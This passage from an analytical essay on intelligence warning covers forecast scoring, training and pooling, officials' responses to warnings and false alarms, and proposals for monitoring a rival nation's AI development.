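The trial also gave participants all 12 facts at once, so it did not test Heuer's idea about evidence that comes in small pieces. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues in which 24 people received evidence in stages. The technique reduced bias only among those without experience in analysis. It did not appear to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses, which is what an analyst of slow change most needs to be able to do.

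### Scored forecasts, training and pooling

Analysts seldom find out how good their long-range predictions were. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) contrasts them with weather forecasters, whose probabilities are accurate on the whole, partly because their organizations give them regular feedback. It recommends judging many forecasts together, since a single forecast may be right or wrong by luck.

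The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues tested training in the four-year forecasting tournament that *Small Steps to Accuracy* also drew on. Less than an hour of instruction, including how to consider how often similar events had happened before, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with an untrained group. The improvement was modest but appeared in every year.

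Pooling forecasts usually helps too, though a plain average is often too cautious. Suppose two analysts start at 50 percent and separate evidence leads each to 70. Their average is 70, but together their evidence justifies 84 percent. Researchers in the tournament corrected for this with formulas such as

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a number above 1 for a pushes it away from 50 percent. Setting a to 2 gives the right answer in this example. If both analysts had read the same report, a should be 1 and the answer should stay at 70, so the correction requires some knowledge of how much their evidence overlaps.

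The American agencies have run their own prediction market. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found that its forecasts were more accurate than those in the agencies' analytic reports. But the reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so readers had to guess what probabilities the analysts meant, and wrong guesses may have made the reports seem less accurate than they were.

These methods have the strongest support of any remedy here, but mainly on questions whose answers are known within about a year. A forecast of a rival's strength in 2040 can't be checked until then, but agencies can break it into yearly questions, such as whether the rival will have launched a fourth submarine of a new class by December. Agencies also need to check whether a good score reflects skill. If one rival program in ten becomes dangerous, an analyst who always says 10 percent will earn a good average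 score of 0.09 without being able to tell which program is dangerous.

### When the warning is right and nobody acts

Erik Dahl found that officials act on precise warnings they trust, but this concerns the step after analysis. His evidence includes "The Plots That Failed" (2011), a study of 176 terrorist plots against American targets that the authorities stopped or that failed for other reasons. In Israel in 2023, the sergeant's warning was precise, but the officer who answered it did not believe it.

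Warnings about slow change are hard to make specific because there is no date or target to report. The nearest equivalent is to tie the warning to a decision. If analysts warn that China's submarine fleet will pass 80 boats in six years, and that a response takes five, a minister knows she has a year to decide. "China is catching up in submarines" gives her no such deadline. Dahl studied attacks, so we can only infer that this kind of precision would work as well for slow change.

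Ikani used 23 public records to apply her grades of warning success to Britain's warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. Performance often differed between analysis, communication and officials' receptivity to warnings, and improving one sometimes made another worse. The three cases illustrate the grades but don't test any remedy.

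A former Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues in The Cipher Brief that officials have good personal reasons to wait before acting on a warning. An official who acts on a false warning is easy to blame, while one who ignores a true warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors. He adds that no office is responsible for turning warnings into decisions. He proposes giving someone that job, rehearsing the response, and defending officials who act prudently on a threat that never arrives. As a former intelligence officer, he has an interest in blaming the officials who receive warnings, and his main example of success is a corporate team he led.

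Repeated false alarms give officials a better reason to wait. Hitler postponed his attack on Western Europe several times in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute. Grabo writes that the warnings were valid when the Dutch and French received them, but both countries had stopped believing them by the time Germany attacked on May 10, 1940.

Their disbelief may have been rational. Suppose an official thinks an agency is equally likely to be good, with half of its warnings coming true, or poor, with only a tenth coming true. She should give its first warning a 30 percent chance of coming true. After three false alarms, she should give the fourth warning about a 16 percent chance. If responding costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, acting is justified only when the chance is above 20 percent, so she should act on the first warning but not the fourth.

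Data on tornadoes suggest that false alarms can kill people. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American districts with different false-alarm records, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. When change is slow, a threat that arrives late also looks to officials like a false alarm. Agencies can reduce the damage by stating a probability and a date. If they give five warnings at 20 percent and one comes true, that is a good record rather than four failures. Stating probabilities and dates also discourages agencies from always reporting the worst case, which Grabo thought would leave them with no credibility.

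### Proposals for watching a rival's AI

Besides the CNAS proposal to track AGI's inputs and performance thresholds, there are proposals for regular net assessments of technology and for closer contact between intelligence agencies and AI researchers. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) included part of what was proposed. Under the plan, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are to update their comparisons of how far the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI, and to give priority to intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The table shows how far the main proposals have progressed.

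| Proposal | Steps taken | Evidence for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Track performance thresholds | CAISI and Britain's AISI test Chinese models | Tests measure ability well until models master them; nobody has tested them as a warning system |
| Track inputs such as chips | The 2025 plan orders more intelligence; private groups publish estimates | Worked for counting missiles, misled analysts about Soviet uranium |
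| Regular net assessments | The 2025 plan orders comparisons of military and intelligence adoption | Practitioners' experience |
| Closer contact with researchers | Companies brief officials informally | The DeepSeek case, in hindsight |
| Red teams and a devil's advocate for policymakers | Proposals | Mixed experiments on devil's advocates, none on forecasting a rival's AI |

An order in a plan doesn't show that anyone has carried it out, and comparing how security services use AI is narrower than comparing the two countries' AI. In 2023 three senators proposed a permanent Office of Global Competition Analysis to make broader comparisons, but their bill did not become law. CAISI's tests are the most developed part of the system, but to set a threshold, the government must also decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches it.

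Chorev and Predd (2025) address that missing step in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argue that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. They want plans for AI to be ready before they are needed. This need not conflict with Grabo's advice, because leaders can plan for the worst without predicting it. CNAS similarly proposes an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An exercise that assumes China is about to develop AGI could make that seem likelier than the evidence warrants, unless some versions include a rival whose progress stalls.

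CNAS also wants a diplomatic channel with China on AI, which could help each side check its fears about the other. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue. But both Beijing and American companies have a stake in what they tell Washington. An agency that relies on the companies for its picture of Chinese AI will hear from people who want tighter controls on their competitors or looser rules for themselves. Academic researchers have less at stake, but they also see less of the companies' private work. Closer contact would probably have prepared officials for DeepSeek, though they would still have had to decide whose forecasts to trust. They could do that better if they recorded how accurate each source's forecasts turned out to be.
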